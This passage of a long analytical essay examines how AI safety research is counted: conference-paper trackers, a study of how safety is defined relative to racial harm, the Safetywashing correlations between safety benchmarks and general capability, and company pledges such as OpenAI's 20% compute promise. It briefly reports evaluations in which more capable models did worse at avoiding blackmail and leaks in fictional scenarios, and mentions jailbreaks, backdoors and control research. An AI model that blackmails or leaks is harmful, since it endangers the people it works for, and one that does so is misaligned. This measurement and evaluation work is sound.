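| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers grew 111-fold over the period, while the number of accepted papers grew about fourfold. NeurIPS 2026 hadn't taken place when the developers made the count, but including it may not change the 8.3% much because the three conferences have similar safety shares.

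The tracker doesn't cover workshop papers, preprints, reports or blog posts, and a lot of safety research appears only in those forms. Its developers therefore present it as a measure of how far safety has become part of wider AI research, and warn against using it to measure the safety field as a whole.

### What the language model decides

The model puts each paper in one of four classes: AI safety (which the developers subtitle "frontier & misalignment"); truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. A paper on reducing a chatbot's false statements would normally belong in the second class, and one on discrimination by hiring software in the third, though both are about harm from AI.

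The model then assigns each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains. The largest are interpretability (657 papers), alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298), red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its faults (286), safeguards (199) and scalable oversight (164). The other 11 share the remaining 267 papers. Control has only 9 and model organisms 5, so both are almost as rare at the conferences as in Delaney's count of company papers.

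Finally, each safety paper gets a score on a seven-point scale for how central safety is to it. The 4.2% doesn't depend on this score, because a paper that barely touches on safety counts as much as one entirely about safety.

This test classifies papers by topic, so the authors' purpose can affect the result only if it shows in the abstract. Suppose two teams find a pattern inside a model that predicts when its answers will be wrong. One team writes that the pattern could help detect deception, and the other writes that it raises scores on a mathematics test. The first paper is more likely to count as safety research, even if the experiments are nearly the same and the first team added its sentence just before submitting. The developers call the border between safety and the neighbouring classes "inherently fuzzy". They publish the classifying model's reasoning for every safety paper, so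 readers can see why each one was counted.

They also wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, which would have been closer to an effect test. They left this out because language models were bad at judging it and even people sometimes disagreed.

### How much depends on two subdomains

Interpretability and alignment training account for 1,114 papers, nearly half the total. The purpose of these two subdomains is also the most open to doubt, because human feedback has commercial value and curiosity motivates some interpretability research. Without them, 1,214 papers remain, or 2.2% of all accepted papers.

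If only these two groups are in dispute, 2.2% is a lower bound, not a corrected figure. It would be right only if no paper in either group had a safety purpose, which is certainly false. The true share is between 2.2% and 4.2%, and someone would have to read the papers to narrow the range. A stricter reader could also exclude adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards, because companies have commercial reasons to want models that resist attacks and refuse dangerous requests. That would leave only 431 papers, or 0.8%.

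### Affiliation as a proxy for purpose

The tracker provides some other evidence about purpose. The developers searched the full text of the safety papers for names on a list of safety organizations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check whether each name was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or just a mention. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* found papers largely by asking safety organizations for them, but the tracker looks for these links only after it has classified a paper, so they can't affect which papers are included.

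In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a tracked organization or funder behind them. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text did, or 16%. The developers describe this share as "slightly shrinking", which seems too mild. Over the whole period, about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had such a link, so by subtraction the share before 2026 was about a third. The developers estimate that the search missed around 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%. The list of tracked organizations could be a bigger source of error if it omits many new ones.

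Affiliation is weak evidence of purpose in either direction. Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, but a company's name on a paper about alignment training doesn't show whether a safety team or a product team wanted the work. A doctoral student with no link to any safety organization may have chosen her topic because she fears a catastrophe. An acknowledgement of a safety funder is probably better evidence, since the funder presumably paid for the work because it bears on safety. Open Philanthropy has 120 acknowledgements, and the Long-Term Future Fund, the next most frequently acknowledged, has 10.

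The ranking of organizations also depends on how the tracker assigns credit. If a paper counts only for the organization that led it, DeepMind drops to 42 papers, behind the fellowship programme MATS with 48 and Mila, a large AI institute in Quebec, with 46. The developers admit that they applied this rule more loosely to non-corporate organizations, so they credited Mila with some papers that its members only co-wrote or mentored.

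The 804 papers from 2026 without a tracked link have two plausible explanations. One is that researchers who have never worked for a safety organization have taken up the field's problems, as academics did with verification. In that case, a count limited to affiliated papers would miss most of the field's success. The other is that people now use the term "safety research" for work on stopping chatbots from following malicious instructions, which became ordinary engineering once chatbots were products. Most of that work would have gone ahead anyway. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, but the tracker can't show in what proportion, because an abstract on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) reads much the same in either case.

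### A count with a motivation gate

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used almost the same four classes but added a check on motivation. They analysed 69,290 papers accepted from 2020 to 2025 by ten conferences: four in machine learning, three in language processing and three in AI ethics. A first pass, which kept doubtful cases, put 3,172 of them in the safety class. In a second pass, a language model scored how central the safety concern was to each paper, giving 1 for a "side note", 2 for a "co-equal goal" and 3 for a "primary goal". Silva and Oduro excluded papers that scored 1.

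This gate removed 990 papers and lowered safety's share from 4.6% to 3.1%. Some of the 990 mentioned a safety benefit only as an aside, and others were doubtful cases that the first pass had kept as a precaution. The gate is close to a purpose test, though it relies on what authors chose to put in the abstract.

It was also the study's least reliable label. A second language model agreed with the first on 85% of a sample of safety and ethics papers. That sounds high, but since most papers pass the gate, two models guessing at their usual rates would have agreed about 72% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the models achieved:

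(85 − 72) / (100 − 72) = 0.46

A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0.46 is moderate. Kappa was 0.89 for the simpler question of whether a paper belonged in the ethics or safety classes. When the two models disagreed on that question, one of the researchers read the abstracts and agreed with the main model in 29 of 34 cases. This is some evidence that the main model is reliable, but the check didn't cover cases where both models were wrong.

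The shares are very close to the tracker's. They were 1.5% in both counts for 2023, 4.0% against the tracker's 4.2% for 2024, and 6.4% against its 6.1% for 2025. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the definitions are very similar and both studies used models from DeepSeek.

Silva and Oduro's data give some evidence on whether the field or the label has spread. The gap between their two passes stayed at roughly 1.5 to 2 percentage points while safety's share grew. By subtraction, the share of screened papers that cleared the gate rose from about a quarter in 2020 to about four fifths in 2025. If authors were increasingly adding a line about safety to unrelated work, one would expect that share to have fallen.

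The change in subjects, however, suggests that the newcomers were interested in products. Alignment training, red-teaming, safeguards and related work grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, as companies released chatbots. Agent foundations, which has little commercial use, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. The number of agent foundations papers rose from 6 to about 8, but their share fell because nearly everything else grew faster. Safety researchers also had their own reasons to turn to language models in those years, so the change doesn't prove that the newcomers were only interested in products.

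### Where racial harm is counted

Silva and Oduro were mainly interested in what the definition of safety leaves out. They drew on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he stood for all of humanity. They expected to find that researchers treat harm to Black people as bias rather than a safety problem, and they set out which results would prove them wrong.

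Of the 2,182 safety papers that passed screening, 8 mention race in the abstract, 6 of them in passing, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. Of the same safety papers, 11% mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Among 254 papers that focus on race, 3 describe the harm in safety vocabulary.

This result follows partly from the definitions. The study classes a paper on social bias in language models as ethics unless the paper treats the bias mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the finding that race research counts as ethics is "partly true by construction". They chose the narrow definition because AI companies use it to decide which risks require action.

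They therefore rely on three measures that they consider independent of the classes: how often safety papers mention race, what words the race-focused papers use, and where those papers appear. The first isn't really independent, since the rule has already moved most papers on bias out of the safety class before anyone searches that class for mentions of race. The second is better, though the usual words for racial harm, "bias" and "fairness", are also typical of ethics papers. The third is the most convincing. The three ethics conferences published 2.5% of all the papers but 55% of those focused on race, while the four machine-learning conferences published 76% of all the papers but 12% of those focused on race.

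Some of the race-focused papers report harm from safety measures. Hate-speech classifiers, alignment training and methods for removing toxic language harmed racialized users, especially speakers of African American English. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's Safety Conception, this work would count as safety research because it aims to reduce harm from AI systems. In this study it counts as ethics, so a funder who used the narrow definition to draw up a safety budget could fund these measures while excluding research on the harm they cause.

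Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. Their counts show where the line falls, but not why it falls there. The same definition also puts 949 privacy papers in the ethics class, regardless of who the victims are, which suggests that it separates kinds of harm as well as kinds of people.

### The source of the 1–3% figure

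Before these counts existed, people arguing that there was little safety research often cited a much lower number. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, wrote that "only an estimated 1-3% of AI publications are on safety". They cite two sources, both from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), but don't explain how they derived the range.

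One source is Toner and Acharya's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), which covers robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Acharya also co-wrote the paper that cites it. The other source is the research almanac of ETO, a CSET project. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that there were about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. The next edition, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, again about 2%.

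The tracker found 215 safety papers for 2019 to 2023. Its count differs from the almanac's partly because the two define safety differently. ETO's *How we define AI safety* explains that the almanac covers research focused on making AI systems do their intended jobs "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. This includes work on robustness, explainability and undesired bias, most of which the tracker puts in other classes. The almanac also covers some training for users and research on how people and AI systems interact.

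ETO excludes research that helps safety only as a by-product, because it requires safety to be an article's main subject. A short impact assessment at the end isn't enough, and an article on improving accuracy in general probably wouldn't count, even though accuracy matters for robustness. The definition also refers to intention, meaning what the system's makers intend the system to do, not the researcher's motive.

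ETO's method of applying this definition could introduce errors. CSET staff labelled a set of articles by hand, and the developers wrote automatic rules to reproduce those labels, keeping only the rules whose positive labels were right at least 74% of the time. Some rules used keywords, and others used clues such as the year of publication. The developers then trained a classifier on the results and ran it on every English-language AI article in their database. If the classifier learned that later articles are more likely to be about safety, part of the measured growth in safety articles may come from that assumption.

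The two counts also have different denominators. The almanac's 2% is a share of all AI research, including much applied work that would never appear at NeurIPS, while the tracker's percentages are shares of the papers at three selective conferences. Together, the figures don't show that safety research quadrupled from 2% to 8%, because the almanac applies a broad definition to a huge body of work and the tracker applies a narrow definition to a small one.

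| Count | Research covered | Earlier share | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | All English-language AI articles | 2% (2018–2023) | – |
| Conference tracker | Three conferences | 1.0% (2022) | 6.1% |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences | 0.5% (2020) | 6.4% |
| *Brainrot* (2026) | Leading AI conferences | 9% (2022) | 12% |

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) estimated that about 2% of papers at the top machine-learning conferences are "safety-relevant", a figure that resembles ETO's but measures something different. It added that most of the other 98% focus on building more powerful systems more quickly. If Ngo is right about applications research, that claim greatly overstates the amount of capabilities research.

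The last row of the table comes from a paper on whether AI makes people addicted or less skilled. The paper's safety category evidently covers much more than the tracker's, and its largest topic is information hazards, such as models that reveal private data. The paper's safety share is nine times the tracker's for 2022 but only twice for 2025. Over those three years, safety's share grew by a third in the paper's count and sixfold in the tracker's, so the definition of safety affects the trend as well as the level.

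## Safety benchmarks that rise with general capability

Researchers often support claims that they have made a model safer by citing its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. But a larger model may score better on a truthfulness benchmark even if the people who trained it had no interest in safety, in which case the improvement is a by-product of greater general capability. In *Safetywashing*, a paper that appeared at NeurIPS in 2024, Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, measured how common this is.

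### Reducing twelve tests to one score

The researchers began with 12 tests of general ability, such as MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics). They ran these on 26 chat models and separately on 27 base models, which are trained to continue text but not to hold a conversation. The results form a matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each test.

They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a test with widely spread scores wouldn't dominate. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns along which the models differ most. The weights make up the first principal component, and the sum is the model's capability score:

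capability score of model i = w₁Bᵢ₁ + w₂Bᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂Bᵢ₁₂

This score accounts for 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' results and 78.3% in the base models', so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others. Among chat models, the scores range from −7.56 for the smallest, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The scores are only useful for comparing models with each other.

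Finally, the researchers ran the safety benchmarks on the same models, reversing scores where needed so that higher always meant safer. They calculated the Spearman correlation between each benchmark and the capability score, which compares how the two rank the models. A correlation of 100% means the same order, −100% the reverse order, and 0 no relation. They repeated the calculation using training computing power in place of the capability score, which they could do for the 21 chat models where they could estimate it. Benchmarks that rose with capability rose about as strongly with computing power, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the choice of those 12 tests.

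### An example with four models

Suppose there are only four models, two tests of ability and two safety benchmarks:

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | −1.9 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 20 | −0.6 | 45 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 0.6 | 42 | 85 |
| D | 80 | 50 | 1.9 | 60 | 55 |

When two tests are positively correlated, the first principal component weights them equally, so the capability score is the sum of the two rescaled results divided by √2. Here that component accounts for 98% of the variance.

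The Spearman correlation for four models is 1 − Σd²/10, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. On truthfulness, only B and C swap places, with a difference of 1 each, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 80%. On jailbreaks, the differences are 2, 1, 1 and 2, so Σd² is 10 and the correlation is 0.

The company that trained D can advertise it as the most truthful of the four models even if none of its staff worked on truthfulness. It can't advertise D as the most resistant to jailbreaks, because C is far more resistant despite being less capable.

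### Benchmarks at both ends of the range

Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have one of 81.5%. Around half the safety benchmarks turned out to track general capability closely. These are some of the results for chat models:

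| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, for research on scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Language questions chosen because they fooled older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
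| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Refusing harmful requests that carry an optimized string of text | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Not seeking power in text-based games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

ANLI and GCG both measure adversarial robustness, but they are at opposite ends of the table. Image benchmarks show a similar split. A benchmark of naturally confusing photographs has a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy, while one of deliberately altered images has a correlation of −41.8%. Under a topic test that lists adversarial robustness, progress on any of these four benchmarks would count as safety work.

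The paper gives plausible arguments for and against working on most of these subjects and calls all of the arguments dubious. For example, one could argue that a very intelligent system won't fall for simple tricks, or that attackers will improve as fast as defenders. Neither argument predicts the difference between ANLI and GCG. The researchers conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide for machine-learning research. The correlations don't support such a broad conclusion, because the study leaves out subjects without established benchmarks, including transparency and hidden backdoors.

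Calibration shows how a benchmark can come to track capability. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. A common measure, the Brier score, is the sum of two terms, with lower totals being better:

Brier score = calibration error + average of p(1 − p)

p is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both have a calibration error of 0. But the second term is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, so the more accurate model gets a better Brier score without being better calibrated. Among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on MMLU, compared with 20.1% for a measure that keeps only the calibration error. The researchers want more safety benchmarks to be designed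 to remove the effect of capability in this way.

### The rule from 2022

The study's standard comes from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. In that earlier paper, Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, who also worked on the study, wrote that safety research should "consistently improve safety more than it would have been improved by default". Companies train more capable models anyway, and some measures of safety improve as a result. Pretraining, for example, makes models more accurate and more robust. Work meant to improve safety can also increase capability. Users prefer clever assistants, so training on their preferences can make a model cleverer.

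They proposed the rule in two strengths. A researcher should at least improve the balance between safety and general capability, and a more cautious one should avoid raising capability at all. The invented models can illustrate the difference. A straight line fitted to the four truthfulness scores rises by about 7 points for each unit of capability, which gives a rough default:

gain beyond the default = change in safety score − 7 × change in capability score

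Suppose a new method raises model C's truthfulness from 42 to 55 and its capability from 0.6 to 0.8. The default accounts for 1.4 of the 13 points, so the method passes the weaker version of the rule with the remaining 11.6. It fails the stricter version because capability also rose. If another team trains a larger version of C and gains one unit of capability and 7 points of truthfulness, the default accounts for all 7 points, and the work gets no credit under either version.

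Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a questionnaire for authors to attach to their papers. Authors check one box if their work advances safety along with, or because of, advances in other capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika completed sample sheets for published papers, including one on adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately altered inputs. Adversarial training clearly improved safety relative to capabilities, since it lowered accuracy on unaltered inputs and made training more expensive.

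Another sheet covers one of their own papers, on whether software agents behave morally in text-based games. They disclose that they sped up a popular software library, which contributes to capabilities research, but they leave the relevant box unticked because other tools already offered similar speed. Authors assessing their own work can usually find a counterfactual argument like this.

One objection to the rule is that some safety problems can't be studied until models are more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that there are plenty of neglected problems to work on now, and that safety researchers can use whatever capabilities others develop. This is a good answer for someone choosing a topic, but a weaker one to Christiano's view that researchers had to build RLHF before they could usefully study its failures. Hendrycks and Mazeika also consider the argument that a company with pure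 motives should race ahead of its competitors. They doubt that anyone could reliably keep a large lead, and think the money might reduce more risk if it went to safety research.

### When purpose and effect disagree

GPQA's makers built this set of graduate-level science questions for safety research, specifically experiments on scalable oversight, so building it passes a purpose test. But its correlation with capability is 77.7%, and *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used it as half of its measure of general capability. If a company raises its GPQA score by training a bigger model, that would not count as progress under the differential test, regardless of why the benchmark was built.

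Work can also pass the differential test without being done for safety. Suppose a bank pays engineers to make its fraud detector's confidence match its success rate, because false alarms cost money. If calibration improves and accuracy stays the same, an auditor who relied only on the differential test would count the project as safety research.

People also disagree about whether benchmarks that openly measure capability are safety work. The forum question *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?* asks how a test of skill at machine-learning research could help regulators, when it would obviously help anyone building an AI to do that research. A benchmark's makers may want to warn governments about dangerous abilities, but a developer can use the same scores to find out what to improve next.

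### What a correlation doesn't show about a method

The 2022 rule compares one method's effects on safety and capability, whereas the 2024 study compares different models on one benchmark. A benchmark's high correlation with general capability across models therefore doesn't mean that a particular method fails the 2022 rule. For example, the new method for model C used a benchmark with an 80% correlation, yet most of its gain went beyond the default. The study acknowledges that the Brier score can be a fair way to compare calibration techniques on a single model.

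Researchers could therefore keep using these benchmarks if they held the model constant. Ren and colleagues reply that a norm like this would be weak, since developers under pressure to raise a popular score will raise it in the easiest way. They have some evidence. Common Corruptions came with a measure that controlled for general capability, but later researchers drifted towards measures that didn't. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes unambiguous questions only to check ordinary question answering. Google DeepMind still reported results on them as a safety metric, although scores on them have a 76.8% correlation with capability.

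Scores on some safety benchmarks rise with general capability, which is a good reason to distrust a company's claim that its new model is safer because it scores higher on TruthfulQA. It is less of a reason to reject a paper that reports results for the same model before and after a change. A funder can ask for the scores before and after the change, which would give reviewers a firmer basis for judgment than NSF's clause on downstream effects.

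Spearman's correlation also ignores the size of differences in score, because it uses only ranks. A benchmark on which every model scores between 80 and 81 can have a correlation of 100%, though a company could gain very little by exploiting it. The researchers therefore looked at how steeply scores rise with capability as well.

### Problems that shrink with scale can still be dangerous

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post presenting the study, advises people to "focus on safety problems that aren't solved with scale". The title refers to computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods that make good use of growing computing power tend to overtake cleverer methods that don't. If bigger models will have fewer misconceptions anyway, a safety researcher may do more good by working on another problem.

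Leaving a safety problem to general capability gains works only if the problem shrinks fast enough. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 4% of a million answers, and its successor does so in 1% of ten million. The benchmark score has improved, but the number of dangerous answers has risen from 40,000 to 100,000. Someone may also need a fix before the larger model exists. The benchmark's correlation with general capability is a reason not to credit the company for the improvement from 4% to 1%, but it doesn't show that the remaining 1% is acceptable.

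The benchmark may also miss the dangerous part of a problem. MT-Bench tests whether people like a model's answers, while many alignment researchers worry about rare cases in which a capable system pursues the wrong goal. According to the study, such cases may persist in more capable models, but current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. If so, the 78.7% correlation is evidence against the benchmark rather than against alignment research.

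A low correlation with general capability also proves little, as the researchers warn. A benchmark that assigned random scores would have a correlation near 0 and would measure nothing. A strongly negative correlation can mean that weak models look safe because they are incompetent. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it could help design weapons, which GPT-2 can't do. AgentHarm, which tests whether an AI agent will carry out harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe. According to Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B scored as the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, though it was one of the least capable.

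### Training can change the correlation

The study's appendix shows how far a correlation can move when developers turn base models into chat models:

| Benchmark | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 69.7% | 81.2% |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 16.6% | 57.8% |
| Social bias, ambiguous questions (BBQ) | 30.8% | −37.3% |
| Social stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | −31.6% | 28.5% |
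| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | −79.2% | −31.4% |

Ren and colleagues say that their results don't change markedly when they use base models. That holds for TruthfulQA and most of the other highly correlated benchmarks, but two of the bias correlations change sign and the correlation for instruction following rises from low to moderate. They recommend remeasuring the correlations as developers adopt new training methods.

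They would even welcome some increases. If a technique made resistance to jailbreaks improve automatically with capability, they would call that a success and advise researchers to work on something else. Later gains in resistance would then stop counting as safety progress under the differential test, much as verification papers stopped qualifying under Riedel and Deibel's rule once other academics took up the subject.

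### Measurements since 2024

The original sample had only 26 chat models, 8 of them from one family, Qwen-1.5. Even with 26 unrelated models, a measured correlation of 33% would be compatible with a true value from slightly below 0 to about 64%. The 40% line therefore separates QuALITY from GCG convincingly, but it does not convincingly separate Discrim-Eval from a moderately correlated benchmark.

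Wang and colleagues came closest to repeating the exercise, with different safety benchmarks and up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of their benchmarks, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of AI agents' actions and say which are unsafe. When the researchers scored models by their accuracy on safe and unsafe records, weighted equally, the scores had a 71% correlation with MMLU. When they scored models by the share of harmless records correctly cleared, the correlation was 16%. The same answers can therefore appear to measure capability or something quite separate, depending on the scoring. The second correlation had been 85% when the researchers had tested only nine models.

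The researchers also measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. More capable models tended to do worse, but the correlation shrank from −44% across 21 models to −16% when they enlarged the sample to 40. Among models from the same developer, the correlations between capability and two measures of safety varied in sign and averaged near zero. Models from different companies could differ considerably in safety even when their capability scores were similar. This suggests that safety scores reflect developers' choices as well as scale, although there were few models per company and the researchers ran each model only once.

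*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), also led by Ren, tries to fix the problem with TruthfulQA by separating honesty from accuracy. It establishes what a model believes and then tests whether the model will contradict that belief under pressure. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. Using accuracy as a stand-in for honesty would therefore have made the larger models look more honest, when they tended to be less so. Because a company can't expect to raise its honesty score just by training a bigger model, a gain on this benchmark is better evidence of safety work.

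*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that capability benchmarks with the same label agreed with each other more than safety benchmarks with the same label did. Correlations between pairs of bias benchmarks, or pairs of refusal benchmarks, were often zero or negative. The paper doesn't treat this as proof of bad design, since bias may have several unrelated aspects. But these low correlations make it risky to conclude from three benchmarks that bias in general is independent of capability.

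Other researchers have mostly adopted the 2024 study's warning. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue for people who write AI standards, lists the danger that companies will present better performance as better safety. *Frontier Lag* (2026) takes the study behind that warning as the closest model for its audit of claims about AI capabilities.

No study seems to have repeated the original correlations on the frontier models of 2026. Ren and colleagues tested open models from 2023 and early 2024 and mostly excluded closed ones for technical reasons. GPT-4o, which they added to the capability scores, was already clearly ahead of every other model in the sample. A funder applying the differential test to a current model would need new measurements, because the published figures describe much weaker models with different training.

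## Company pledges of compute and money for safety

Papers and benchmark scores measure the output of research. Companies also pledge inputs, usually a share of their money or compute (the computing power of their chips). Checking a pledge requires deciding which work counts toward the share and which total the share is taken from, even though a single percentage looks easier to check than the relevance of a thousand abstracts.

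### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had worked on the 2017 experiments with human feedback, led the team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

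In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date". If that total was 100 units, the company owed 20, and it would still owe 20 if it had 1,000 units by 2027. "Secured" might also cover chips on order. The announcement did not give the total, so nobody outside the company could calculate a fifth of it.

People inside had trouble too. Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, spoke to a source familiar with the team's work who said that there was never a clear metric for calculating the 20%. According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, the source said that the team never learnt which of several schedules the company meant. Suppose the compute secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year:

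| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most of it in the last year | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 20 |

Only the first reading gives the problem a fifth of what those chips could do in four years. The others give it a twentieth.

OpenAI also pledged the compute to solving a problem rather than to a particular team. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, "from developing new methods to scaling them up to deployment". On a generous reading, a product team that put an alignment method into ChatGPT could have counted its compute toward the pledge.

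Other parts of the announcement count against that reading. OpenAI described the team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models and on misuse, bias and disinformation. It also wrote that human feedback would not scale to superintelligence, because people can't reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Ordinary human-feedback training therefore shouldn't count. The distinction is less clear in practice, because training models on human feedback was one of three areas of work for Leike's earlier alignment team. Most of that team moved to Superalignment, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). If some of them had continued an old project, a count by team would have included it, but a count based on the stated problem might not.

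The research plan would have let OpenAI count much more compute as safety work. The team's goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of compute. A model that can do alignment research as well as a person can probably do other AI research too, so OpenAI could have trained its next flagship model, called it a step towards the automated researcher, and used up the whole 20% on one run. The counterfactual test would exclude such a run if the company was going to train the same model anyway, but the pledge didn't include that test.

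### What the team received

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI within days of each other, and the company disbanded the team of about 25 people. Half a dozen sources told Kahn the team had never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team had a far smaller allocation in the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for more between reviews. Five sources said access got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, in which Sutskever had taken part, but another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

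The anonymous sources described the team's allocation, whereas the pledge covered all work on the problem. Compute used by other teams could in principle have made up some of the difference. OpenAI could have tested that by publishing a total, but it didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. Leike had said publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him in their reply and said the company had to keep improving its safety work, but Kahn quotes nothing from them about the 20%.

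They did describe a change of approach, in which they wanted more testing of models under development, less theoretical work on future ones, and "harmony of safety and capabilities". That may be a good way to build safer products, but it makes a compute pledge harder to check, because the same training run serves both safety and capabilities.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what the pledge meant. Most people who read "20%" in 2023 presumably took it to mean a fifth of the company's compute, and if Kahn's sources are right, the team didn't get that much. On the last reading in the table, though, OpenAI owed almost nothing yet when it disbanded the team, and it can't break the pledge until July 2027.

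There is little later evidence on the amount. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1–2% of compute but leaves out which total this is a share of. If OpenAI's compute had doubled since July 2023, 2% of the new total would be 4% of the old one, close to the 5% a year in the second reading.

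### The demand for a third

On 20 May 2024, the day before Kahn's report, Science published the article by Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors that contains the 1–3% estimate of safety's share of publications. They want large technology companies and public research funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on a list of research challenges and on "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". In October 2023 they had released an earlier version with the same demand, which VentureBeat's *AI godfathers Bengio and Hinton* reported as addressed to companies and governments.

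The list works as a topic test, and it is much broader than OpenAI's pledge. It includes oversight, robustness, interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to assess alignment. It also includes reducing bias, representing the values of the many populations that AI will affect, and defending against cyberattacks and influence operations that use AI. The phrase about safety and ethical use is even broader. A company could reasonably say that a filter that blocks abusive text helps to ensure ethical use, even though the filter needs no research breakthrough.

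Bengio and colleagues' argument for the funding is narrower than the list. They write that companies can't solve these problems just by training bigger models, and that the problems probably won't go away as systems become more capable. That could serve as an eligibility rule, much like Open Philanthropy's exclusion of hallucinations, but they give it as a reason to spend more. They also say that some aspects of robustness improve with scale, so a company could put those improvements under "robustness" and count the cost of a larger model as safety spending.

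They describe a third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". Taken literally, this means capabilities research would also get about a third, leaving another third for something else. This fits Ngo's view that much of machine learning is applications research. If a company treats everything outside safety as capabilities research, capabilities would get two thirds, twice as much as safety.

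A share of the R&D budget at least grows with the budget, unlike OpenAI's fixed amount, but the company decides what counts as R&D. Suppose its R&D budget is 100, with 20 spent on safety and 50 on making models faster. If it reclassifies 40 of the speed work as product engineering, the R&D budget falls to 60 and safety's share rises from a fifth to a third.

### Reaching the target by relabelling

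A company can do the same thing from the other side by widening the definition of safety. Suppose it has a research and development budget of $1 billion and does $50 million of research on deceptive models and ways to control them. It then adds existing work to the safety total, one kind at a time:

| Work counted | Cost ($ million) | Running total | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception and control | 50 | 50 | 5% |
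| Human-feedback training | 120 | 170 | 17% |
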